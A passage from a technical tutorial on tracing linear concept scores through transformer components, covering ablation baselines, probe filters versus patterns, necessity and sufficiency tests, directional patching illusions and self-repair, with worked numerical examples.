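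Subtracting two graphs still compares only the endpoints. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) instead follows the change from one state to the other. The study adds a concept vector to a model's activations and explains how this changes the model's decision about whether it detects an injected concept. Let y be the measure of that decision and t the strength of the added vector. For each feature, the method combines two derivatives along the way:

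importance of feature i = ∫ (∂y/∂f_i)(∂f_i/∂t) dt

The first derivative is how strongly the feature affects the decision, and the second is how fast the feature responds to the added vector. Like integrated gradients, this method accounts for features that switch on partway and effects that level off. For the soup prompts, we could move the input gradually from "hated" to "loved" and use the concept score as y, although the inputs in between don't correspond to any real word.

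### Using neurons instead of transcoder features

A graph of the model's own neurons has no transcoder errors. ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs), a 2026 library from the AI research organisation Transluce, traces MLP neurons in Llama and Qwen models. It first calculates neuron attributions across a dataset, then groups neurons with similar patterns of activation and contribution. For each group, it describes the inputs that activate it and the outputs it supports. Researchers can test these descriptions by steering the groups.

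Grouping helps because single neurons are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also group related features, but by hand, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough for all their cases. Automatic groups make it easier to compare many prompts, but they depend on the dataset, since neurons that act together on film reviews may not do so on news articles.

Using neurons instead of transcoders also reintroduces nonlinear responses, so computing attributions through them requires a gradient or some other approximation. Ameisen and colleagues found both kinds of transcoder more interpretable than neurons, even after discarding the neurons' weaker activations, but they still expect graphs of raw neurons to be useful.

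### Different graphs for the same computation

Even when a search finds an accurate graph, that graph may not be the only good explanation of how the model performs the task. Palit and colleagues cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found that circuits with different structures can perform the same task.

The choice of transcoder alone can change which mechanism the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. The second graph is easier to read, but it omits a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph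 misrepresents the mechanism.

Palit and colleagues found that their graphs varied between prompts but had a common core. The features that best predicted a concept's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They take this as support for the finding that many circuits can do the same job. But different prompts contain different words, so we would expect their graphs to differ even if the model always used the same mechanism. The common core also results partly from how they chose its features, since a feature that almost never appears can't predict much across 100 prompts.

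A better test would keep the prompt and direction fixed and build a separate graph with each of several transcoders. If every graph traces the sentiment score back to "loved" through features for praise, that route is less likely to be an artefact of one transcoder. If one graph has a single feature where another has a chain of seven, we can still tell which word the signal came from, but not how many steps the model took.

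## How do the results change with the baseline and with the direction chosen?

Direct feature attribution is exact, but its results, like those of the other methods, depend on the baseline and on how d was found.

With a baseline, component i's direct contribution becomes

d·(c_i − c_i,base)

where c_i is its output on the prompt and c_i,base is its output in the reference state. A baseline of zero gives the original split. For another baseline, we can run the model on a large collection of ordinary texts and average what each component writes along d. Here are the results for the soup prompt, with invented dataset means:

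| Component | Against zero | Against the negative twin | Dataset mean | Against the dataset mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| MLP M | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **2.8** | **6.4** | **3.6** |

MLP M has the largest contribution when the baseline is zero, but it contributes almost nothing when the baseline is the negative twin or the dataset mean. It writes about 3.9 on an average text, so little of its 4.0 is specific to this prompt. Head A has the largest contribution against both the negative twin and the dataset mean.

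Head B contributes 1.5 against the dataset mean but only 0.1 against the twin. It writes more along d on the soup prompt than on a typical text, but almost the same amount whether the speaker loved or hated the soup. Head B therefore probably responds to the topic rather than the tone, and d happens to overlap with what it writes. We could check this by running the model on a neutral sentence about soup and on an enthusiastic sentence about something else. Palit and colleagues found a feature that was active almost equally often on positive and negative film reviews, which may be a similar case.

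The negative twin is the most useful baseline for finding where the positive signal comes from. The dataset mean is better for finding what makes the prompt unusual, and zero is better for accounting for the whole score.

### What each baseline removes

For a direct contribution, changing the baseline only changes the value subtracted. In activation patching, the baseline replaces the component's output, so later components also respond to it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of this replacement. Deletion is the loss of the information in the original output. Spoofing occurs when the replacement brings in other information, which may lead later components to treat the prompt as a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Someone measuring a component's importance usually wants only the effect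 of deletion.

| Baseline | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component wrote | It also removes output that is there on every text, which later components may rely on |
| Dataset mean | What is unusual about this prompt | The average may be a value that no text produces |
| Matched counterfactual prompt | What differs between the two prompts | It misses what they share, and the patched run mixes signals from both |
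| Random resampling | The effect of swapping in the component's output from other texts | That output may contradict the rest of the prompt |
| Learned constant | The least damage that any fixed replacement can do | It depends on the measure of damage and may be unlike any real output |

Suppose head B writes 2.0 on texts about food and nothing on other texts, and a quarter of the dataset is about food. Its mean is then 0.5, a value it never writes. If a later neuron switches on when B's signal exceeds 1.0, it is on for a quarter of the texts but always off when we replace B's output with its mean. With random resampling, the neuron is on in a quarter of the draws, matching its rate in the dataset. On a food text, both methods lower B's direct contribution by 1.5 on average, so they differ only in the indirect effects. However, resampling needs many draws, and each draw also brings in everything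 else B wrote on the sampled text.

Li and Janson call an ablation total when the value substituted for a component's output carries no information about the prompt. Zero, the mean, a randomly resampled value and a learned constant all qualify. A value from a counterfactual prompt doesn't, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original. This is often an advantage when tracing a concept such as tone, because we want to remove the sentence's tone and keep its topic and grammar.

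Li and Janson choose the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least:

a* = the a that minimises E[L(predictions with the component set to a, original predictions)]

Here E is the average over prompts, and L measures how far apart the predictions are. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues use the same procedure, with up to 1,000 training steps, to prepare reference activations for their benchmark. No total ablation can do less damage on average than the optimal one, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that minimum to spoofing.

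For a concept score, the constant needs a different target. We could choose it to minimize the squared error between the new s and the original, with the other writers fixed. Its best value along d is then the component's mean along d, so a learned constant has no advantage over the mean for direct contributions measured this way, though it may still help with indirect effects.

### Measured effects of the baseline

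Li and Janson compared these methods on every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, using the prompts about John and Mary. For the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with random ones. The second column gives the rank correlation between each method's results and those from counterfactual prompts. The third gives the damage each method did to the median component, relative to a learned constant.

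| Baseline | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts | Damage relative to a learned constant |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 9.0 times |
| Random resampling | 0.83 | 5.6 times |
| Dataset mean | 0.83 | 3.0 times |
| Learned constant | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 1.00 | 1.1 times |

The zero baseline gives the largest effects and the ranking least similar to the one from counterfactual prompts. The mean and random resampling baselines match the counterfactual ranking about equally well, even though resampling does nearly twice as much damage. Effect sizes are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different baselines, even where the rankings are similar.

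Some studies instead add large random noise to the embeddings of the key words and then patch in the original activations. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". When they patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With word swaps, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and barely stood out. On arithmetic in GPT-J, however, swaps sometimes gave the sharper result.

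Noise can also damage the mechanism under study. On ordinary prompts about John and Mary, the heads that copy the right name give it 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they show the same pattern with the names reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). Restoring the values of the heads that direct their attention recovers the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda consider this tentative evidence that noise takes the model outside its normal range, and they recommend swaps wherever possible.

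The baseline also affects how well a whole set of components seems to explain a behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their name-choosing circuit with average values and kept 87% of the logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Random resampling gave lower scores than average values did. Replacing outputs at every token position also gave lower scores than replacing only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components gave higher scores. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average.

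A toy model in the same study shows why there may be no single correct baseline. The model runs a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes the positions, so it appears necessary. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection appears irrelevant. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. For the soup prompt, we likewise have to decide whether MLP M's usual 3.9 is part of what we want to explain.

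Attribution methods can still disagree when they use the same baseline. Arora and colleagues compared several methods using counterfactual prompts and found that the methods' rankings differed mostly on MLPs. All these experiments measured next-token predictions, so we don't know how large the differences would be for concept scores. Spoofing can affect indirect effects on a concept score but not direct contributions, because nothing in the model responds to the substitute when direct contributions are measured.

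### The zero point of a probe

In the soup example, the probe's constant b puts the boundary between the classes at 8.6, so the positive prompt's score of 10.0 is only 1.4 above it. A score of zero has no special meaning, because b can offset any fixed shift in the scores.

Suppose a component adds the same extra vector v to the stream on every prompt. If we lower the probe's bias b by w·v, the probe will classify every prompt as before. The component's contribution measured against zero changes by w·v, but its contribution measured against the negative twin stays the same because v cancels in the subtraction.

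The difference of means doesn't provide a value for b, so researchers must choose a threshold to set it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, places the threshold halfway between the projected class means. This midpoint treats the two classes equally, but it is a convention that the model doesn't determine.

Some probes have a different zero point built in. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether an activation will produce the right answer when copied into a prompt that asks for a direct answer. Before training, they subtracted each dimension's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Without b, such a probe gives zero at the average activation of its training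 set. To trace it in the original residual stream, we must first divide each weight by its dimension's standard deviation, because the unchanged weights would give a different direction.

### What the contributions add up to

For a difference-of-means direction, the contributions against the opposite class have a simple total. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average residual streams for prompts with and without the concept, and scale the direction to length one:

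d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Now average each component's output over the two classes, and call the averages c̄_i⁺ and c̄_i⁻. Because the components' outputs add up to the stream,

Σ_i d·(c̄_i⁺ − c̄_i⁻) = d·(μ₊ − μ₋) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The contributions therefore add up to the distance between the class means, and the calculation uses no threshold. Any other direction of length one gives a total no larger than this. If the two soup prompts were the class means and d were the difference-of-means direction, the distance would be 2.8, and head A would account for 2.5 of it, or 89%.

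The equality holds for the prompts that we used to calculate d. On new prompts, the total will usually be smaller, because part of the measured distance is due to chance. If we randomly split 32 unrelated prompts into two classes of 16, the class averages would still typically be √(2/16), or about 0.35, times as far apart as a typical prompt is from the overall mean. The contributions would add up exactly to that distance and seem to explain a concept, even though the classes differ only by chance.

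Matched pairs reduce this problem because most of the random variation cancels within each pair. Separate test prompts show how much remains. Heidari and colleagues evaluated their direction on four datasets that they kept separate from their 16 pairs, and a trace should be tested on separate data too.

### Filters and patterns

A probe's weights show how to detect a concept, which is different from how the model writes it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this difference for brain recordings, calling the vector that extracts a signal a filter and the vector along which the signal appears in the data a pattern.

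Take a residual stream with two dimensions:

x₁ = concept + noise

x₂ = noise

The filter w = (1, −1) recovers the concept exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = concept. It gives x₂, which contains no information about the concept, as much weight as x₁. In the original example, one sensor records brain activity mixed with the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues also give a case where the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one.

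Suppose head P writes (concept + noise, 0) and head Q writes (0, noise). On a prompt where the concept is 3 and the noise is −4, we get:

| Direction | Head P | Head Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, −1) | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pattern (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only head P's output depends on the concept. With the filter, however, head Q gets credit for the whole positive signal and P's contribution is negative, because Q's noise cancels the noise in P's output. The pattern gives Q no credit, but the pattern's score is negative even though the concept is positive, because the noise remains.

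If the noise is unrelated to the concept, averaging over many prompts solves both problems. Q then writes the same amount on average with and without the concept, so it contributes nothing to the difference between the classes along either direction, and P accounts for the whole difference. One matched pair is enough if the noise is the same on both prompts.

We can also turn a filter into its pattern. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the dimensions vary together, then

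a = Σw / Var(w·x)

Each entry of a is the covariance between one dimension and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, a = (1, 0) when the noise is unrelated to the concept. The calculation needs only the activations and the scores.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that with two equally large classes, the pattern of a concept points in the same direction as the difference of means. They describe the pattern as the direction along which a model writes the concept. In a two-dimensional example, removing the pattern from the stream leaves (0, noise), which no longer contains the concept. Removing the filter instead leaves concept/2 + noise in both dimensions, so another probe can still partly read the concept.

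In language models, a probe's weight vector and its pattern can point in very different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas examined 150 probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine similarity between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similarity of 0.30 means that the pattern direction accounts for 9% of the weight vector's squared length. The median similarity between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99.

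The weights were also less stable than the patterns. The researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns. Retraining the probe could therefore be enough to change a ranking of components based on the weights.

There are also directions between the two. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the family

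w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means, and a small one gives more weight to cancelling noise. In the two-dimensional example, if the noise has variance v and the concept is constant within each class, the direction is (v + λ, −v). Setting λ = v and scaling the first entry to 1 gives (1, −0.5), which halves head Q's misleading contribution from 4 to 2.

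Sadeghi and Becker tested which of these directions best detects truthfulness and sentiment, and which best changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

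These results show what later components respond to, but not which earlier components wrote the signal. A stronger reason to use the difference of means to find those earlier components is that it follows how the activations change with the concept. The filter is the right choice for explaining why a particular probe gave a high score, for example when a developer uses the probe to monitor a model.

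Trying another direction on stored outputs takes little compute, so we can repeat a trace for several values of λ and see whether the ranking holds. We can also compare the results with those for random directions of the same length, as Heidari and colleagues did for their probe's correlations. In a stream with D dimensions, the dot product of an output of length r with a random direction is typically about r/√D in size. With 4,096 dimensions and an output of length 64, that is 1.0, so a contribution of 1.0 from such a component wouldn't be remarkable.

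### Correlated concepts

The difference of means includes everything that differs between the classes on average. If most of the positive prompts are about food and most of the negative ones are about films, head B will get credit for the topic even when we compare the classes. Fel and colleagues show that the difference of means recovers the concept's own direction, but their result assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data.

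Simple baselines can reveal overlap between a concept and surface features of the prompts. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, surface features predicted the model's choice with a balanced accuracy of about 0.80, compared with 0.97 for the best probe. The paper therefore compares the probe with the surface features rather than with chance.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether their probes only detected how far into the reasoning an activation occurred. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, so that a probe could learn only each position's success rate. At the main layer of LLaMA, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the probes trained on the true labels, so position explained only a small part of the result.

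The best remedy is to balance the prompts, for example by using every topic with both tones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe how to do this for questions about which of two animals is bigger. Adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels any general preference for common words, and swapping the order of the animals cancels a preference for the one mentioned last. They warn that averaging can also hide mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

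If we can't balance the prompts, we can remove the other concept from the direction. Let u be a direction of length one for the other concept. Then

d′ = d − (d·u)u

is orthogonal to u, and component i's contribution becomes

d′·c_i = d·c_i − (d·u)(u·c_i)

Suppose u represents food and d·u is 0.5. If head B's output has a dot product of 4.0 with u, removing u lowers head B's contribution from 2.0 to zero. If head A's output has a dot product of only 0.2 with u, its contribution falls from 3.0 to 2.9. To remove several concepts, we first make their directions orthogonal to one another and then subtract the part along each direction, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors.

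Removing the overlap with another concept can also remove part of the concept being studied. Suppose d is the true direction of the concept being studied, u is the direction of the other concept, and d·u = 0.6. A component that writes exactly along d keeps only 1 − 0.6² = 64% of its measured contribution, although its output hasn't changed. The new direction d′ filters out the other concept, but it is no longer the direction in which the model writes the concept being studied. Fel and colleagues note that a trained filter also cancels the part that a concept shares with a correlated one.

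Tracing both d and d′ is therefore worthwhile. A component that contributes strongly to both is a good candidate for writing the concept. A component that contributes strongly to d but not to d′ may write the other concept or something the two concepts share, and distinguishing these possibilities requires better-balanced prompts.

### Choosing the layer and the token position

A score read at a later layer includes contributions from more components. Just before MLP M, the soup prompts score 6.0 and 3.4 along the same d. With zero as the baseline, head A contributes the most at this point (3.0), but just after M, M contributes the most (4.0). With the negative twin as the baseline, head A contributes the most at both points, accounting for 96% of the gap before M and 89% after it. A matched prompt can therefore make the ranking less sensitive to the choice of layer.

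Each layer normally needs its own d, and probe accuracy often doesn't help much in choosing the layer. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths, and the layer they had picked in advance was on average within 0.004 AUROC of the best. Layers with similar probe accuracy can still respond quite differently to an intervention. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes did almost equally well at layers 23, 25 and 27, but rotating the activation before the answer towards the average of those that had led to the right answer raised the model's accuracy to 76%, 82% and 85% respectively.

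To compare two recipes for finding a direction, we should read both at the same layer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* plots its three recipes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one each at layers 14, 20 and 26. Traces from these directions could differ because of the recipes or because of the layers in between.

The token position determines which kind of component we find. The embedding and MLP layers may write most of the sentiment score at "loved", but attention heads have to bring the signal to the final "was". Both traces can be correct, because they explain different scores. Sadeghi and Becker found that the score at the last token separated the classes better than the highest score at any token, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models.

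For one model, Heidari and colleagues also averaged the score over all the prompt's tokens. We can still divide this average exactly among the components by averaging each one's contributions over the tokens. But the average mixes the words where the model computes the signal with those that only receive it. Taking the highest score is riskier, because the highest-scoring token may be "loved" in one prompt and "was" in the paired prompt. We would then be comparing what the components wrote at different words, and part of the difference would have nothing to do with sentiment.

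## How can one test whether the named components are necessary and sufficient?

A trace ends with a list of components, such as head A for the soup prompt. We can intervene on the model to test whether the score depends on these components and whether they are enough to produce it. Each test mixes activations from the positive prompt with activations from a base run. We'll use the negative twin as the base, but a neutral prompt such as "I bought the soup. It was" would also work.

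| Test | Prompt we run | Outputs we bring in from the other prompt | Score if all other writers stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Positive | Head A's | 7.5 |
| Sufficiency | Negative twin | Head A's | 9.7 |
| Complement | Negative twin | Everyone else's | 7.5 |

If head A is necessary, the first test should lower the score from 10.0 to nearly 7.2. If it is sufficient, the second should raise the score from 7.2 to nearly 10.0. The complement test measures how much the other components raise the score without head A, so we expect little change from 7.2. We have to hold head A at its base output in this test, because otherwise it would read the positive signals we brought in and might write a positive signal again.

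### What the arithmetic guarantees

All the scores in the last column can be calculated from the attribution table without an experiment, because s is a sum and the other writers keep their outputs. The necessity and complement tests produce the same stream, with 0.5 from head A and the positive prompt's values from everything else. We named head A because it accounts for most of the gap between the prompts, so it was bound to do well on these tests.

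A test of the score s provides evidence when the result could have turned out differently. It could if we let later components recompute, since they may add to the change or cancel it, or if the list includes a component such as head E, which writes nothing along d and affects the score only through head A. In the complement test, we use stored outputs for every other writer, so we can always calculate the effect on s by arithmetic alone. We can't calculate the effect on the model's answer this way, because the layers above the one where we read s still have to compute that answer.

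The sufficiency test is easier to pass with a longer list, since a list of all the components restores the whole score. A high result therefore means little unless we also know how long the list is.

### Random sets and new prompts

Random sets of the same size show how much of a result is due to size alone. If the list has two heads and an MLP layer, we can draw 99 random sets with the same makeup and run the same tests on each. If the list were no better than a random choice, it would beat all 99 only about once in 100. The random sets should come from similar layers, because a change in an early layer can disturb everything after it.

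The test should use new prompts, because some components will have ranked high on the tracing prompts by luck. Even then, the results support a claim only about similar texts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the claim, since components that explain a behaviour on one kind of text may do something else on another.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that 28% to 48% of the upstream components in four open-weight models kept 88% to 101% of the steering effect, while the excluded components mostly failed to induce refusal on their own. The excluded components were the majority in every model, so their failure can't be explained by there being fewer of them. But the retained set is still large. Steering also tests what components can do under intervention, which may differ from what they do when the model refuses an ordinary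 request.

### How much the list explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how closely a model behaves like the original when everything outside the list gets its input from a counterfactual prompt. For a concept score, their measure is

proportion explained = 1 − (average of |s_kept − s_full|) / (average of |s_base − s_full|)

Here s_full is the score on the original prompt, s_base is the score on the counterfactual prompt, and s_kept is the score when only the listed components run normally. Keeping just head A's output gives a score of 9.7, so the proportion explained is 1 − 0.3/2.8 = 89%. The absolute values keep errors in opposite directions from cancelling.

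They used this measure to test a popular explanation of how models repeat text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can complete the name with "athan" because the name appeared earlier. According to the explanation, one head labels each token with the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses these labels to find the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it.

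In a two-layer model with only attention heads, the researchers turned this explanation into separate claims about what the induction heads' values, queries and keys depend on. The claims explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the induction heads' effect on next-token loss when tested separately, but only 28% when tested together, so the explanation was much less complete than any of the separate tests suggested. Allowing more routes through the first layer raised the joint result to 49%.

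The choice of outcome measure can also make a list of components look better than it is. If a model is usually right and confident, a counterfactual prompt makes its loss on the right token very large, so even a poor explanation may seem to recover nearly everything. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess instead.

### Measuring the score and the answer

Every test should record both the concept score and the model's behaviour. For the soup prompt, the behaviour could be the difference between the logits of "delicious" and "awful" as the next word. These are the possible results of a necessity test:

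| Concept score | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Changes | The components write along d, and the answer may depend on it |
| Falls | Stays the same | The components write along d, but this answer doesn't need the signal |
| Stays the same | Changes | The components affect the answer by another route |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model doesn't need them here, or other components compensate |

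Palit and colleagues' probe-only features for toxicity belong in the second row because they were necessary for the score, but the predicted tokens didn't depend on them.

Even when both outcomes change, the answer may not depend on d. Replacing head A's output also replaces everything else the head writes, such as the name of the food, and this may have changed the answer instead. We can check by changing only the part of the output that lies along d.

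### Patching along the direction

Directional patching changes head A's contribution along d from 3.0 to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the head's output alone. If the answer changes as much as it did when we replaced the whole output, the contribution along d is probably what mattered.

We can also patch the whole residual stream along d at the layer where we read s. The score then changes from 10.0 to exactly 7.2. This would happen with any direction, including a meaningless one, so it isn't evidence for d. We can only find out whether the model uses the signal by measuring the effect on later layers.

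Random directions are a useful control, but swapping the part of a head's output along a random direction usually does almost nothing. Suppose head A's two outputs differ by a vector of length 5 in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, and by 2.5 along d. Along a random direction, they typically differ by only about 0.08. A fairer control shifts the output by the same 2.5 along the random direction.

### Can a patch activate a dormant pathway?

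Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a directional patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Imagine a component with two activations. The first is 2 on positive prompts and −2 on negative ones, but nothing reads it. The second is 0 on both, but it would change the answer if it rose. Now patch from a positive prompt into a negative one along v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two:

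(−2, 0) + (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2)

The second activation is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt, and the answer changes. Copying both activations from the positive prompt would have given (2, 0), which has no effect on the answer, so the change doesn't show that v carries the concept. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small, using the prompts about John and Mary. They trained a direction so that patching along it would change the model's answer. The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, although it was in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the task. An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. If it has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have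 no effect on its output. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this problem, and they found a direction there for the same information, which passed further checks.

Makelov et al. (2023) test for an illusion by removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching again. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect a dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit carries the signal. Patching this unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the correct output, 5. Patching with only the connected part of the unit's direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives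 1.8.

This example is weaker than it looks because the formula for directional patching needs a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If we rescale it, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' implementation did rescale, but say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger.

Their other objections don't rely on the example. They see nothing illusory about a representation that includes disconnected directions, because a model's activations naturally vary along such directions too. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 Small weak. The patches in MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model itself gets 91.6% of the prompts right.

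*Whose Effect Is It?* offers a more general check, comparing the patch with one that replaces the whole state at the same place. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example with two activations, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −2), which moves the answer back by as much as v moved it forward. The two effects sum to zero, which is also the effect of copying both activations. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

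Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to select such parts. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state just before the output. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead removed most of the excess across models and tasks.

Difference-of-means directions and ordinary probes are less exposed to this problem because they aren't trained on the effect of a patch. They could still include a disconnected part by accident, so it's still worth comparing a patch along the direction with a patch of the whole output. If patching head A along d changes the answer more than replacing A's entire output, the extra effect shouldn't count as stronger evidence for d.

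### When other components compensate

A necessity test can also underestimate a component. In the earlier examples, MLP M hardly reacted to head A. Suppose instead that M counteracts it. If we replace head A's output with its value on the negative twin, the score should fall by 2.5. But M responds by writing 0.7 more:

| Component | Positive prompt | Head A replaced | Head A and MLP M replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
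| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| MLP M | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| **Concept score s** | **10.0** | **8.2** | **7.3** |

The score falls by only 1.8. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

self-repair = total change − change in direct effect = −1.8 − (−2.5) = 0.7

McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer mostly had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected the effect to be at least as large, since the removal might also break later layers. Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text and found self-repair there too. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the model did better without a head that had seemed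 to help.

They traced part of the repair to the final normalisation, whose scale σ often shrinks when a head is removed. This made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they treat as a rough guide. A concept score read from the raw stream can't be repaired in this way, because no normalisation comes between the last component that writes to the stream and the score.

Another part of the repair came from MLP neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and erase less once the head is removed. A few neurons often did much of this repair, but which ones depended on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens studied. A list of compensating neurons from one prompt may therefore be of little use on another.

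### Compensation that was there all along

Erasing neurons are already active before anyone removes a head, and newer studies suggest that this is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to partly oppose the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing it could even lead the next layer to write in the direction of the missing output, which looks like repair.

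This pattern was not found in GPT-2, which many patching studies use, so results from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how much compensation to expect in newer models. The pattern also affects where to read a concept score, because a layer's contribution may shrink as soon as the next layer has run.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

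On this account, removing a component releases opposition that was already there, rather than switching on a backup. But Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights clearly favour or suppress words for true or false, so opposition may be less common among other components. They also studied only one task.

Their results help explain why different ablations produce different amounts of repair. They place each replacement value v on a common scale, which they call the dose:

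λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one. For head A, m is 1.75 and Δ is −2.5. Its normal output of 3.0 has a dose of 1, and its output on the negative twin has a dose of −1. Setting head A to its dataset mean of 1.0 gives a dose of −0.6, and setting it to zero gives −1.4. If M responds in proportion to the dose, it writes 0.56 more after mean ablation and 0.84 more after zero ablation. M would seem to repair more after zero ablation, although it follows the same rule in both experiments. That rule is also less certain for zero ablation here, because Ahmad and colleagues confirmed it only for doses between −1 and 1, and −1.4 is outside that range.

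Later heads can compensate in response to indirect effects of a component's removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The net response of the backup heads grew, and the heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped doing so. But when the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded. The effect of the loss must have reached them through the rest of the model, so blocking one path won't always prevent compensation.

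### Removing components together

The remedy is to replace components jointly. In the table above, replacing head A and MLP M together lowers the score by 2.7. Replacing head A alone lowers it by 1.8, and replacing M alone lowers it by 0.2, which makes 2.0. The missing 0.7 is the amount by which M compensated for head A:

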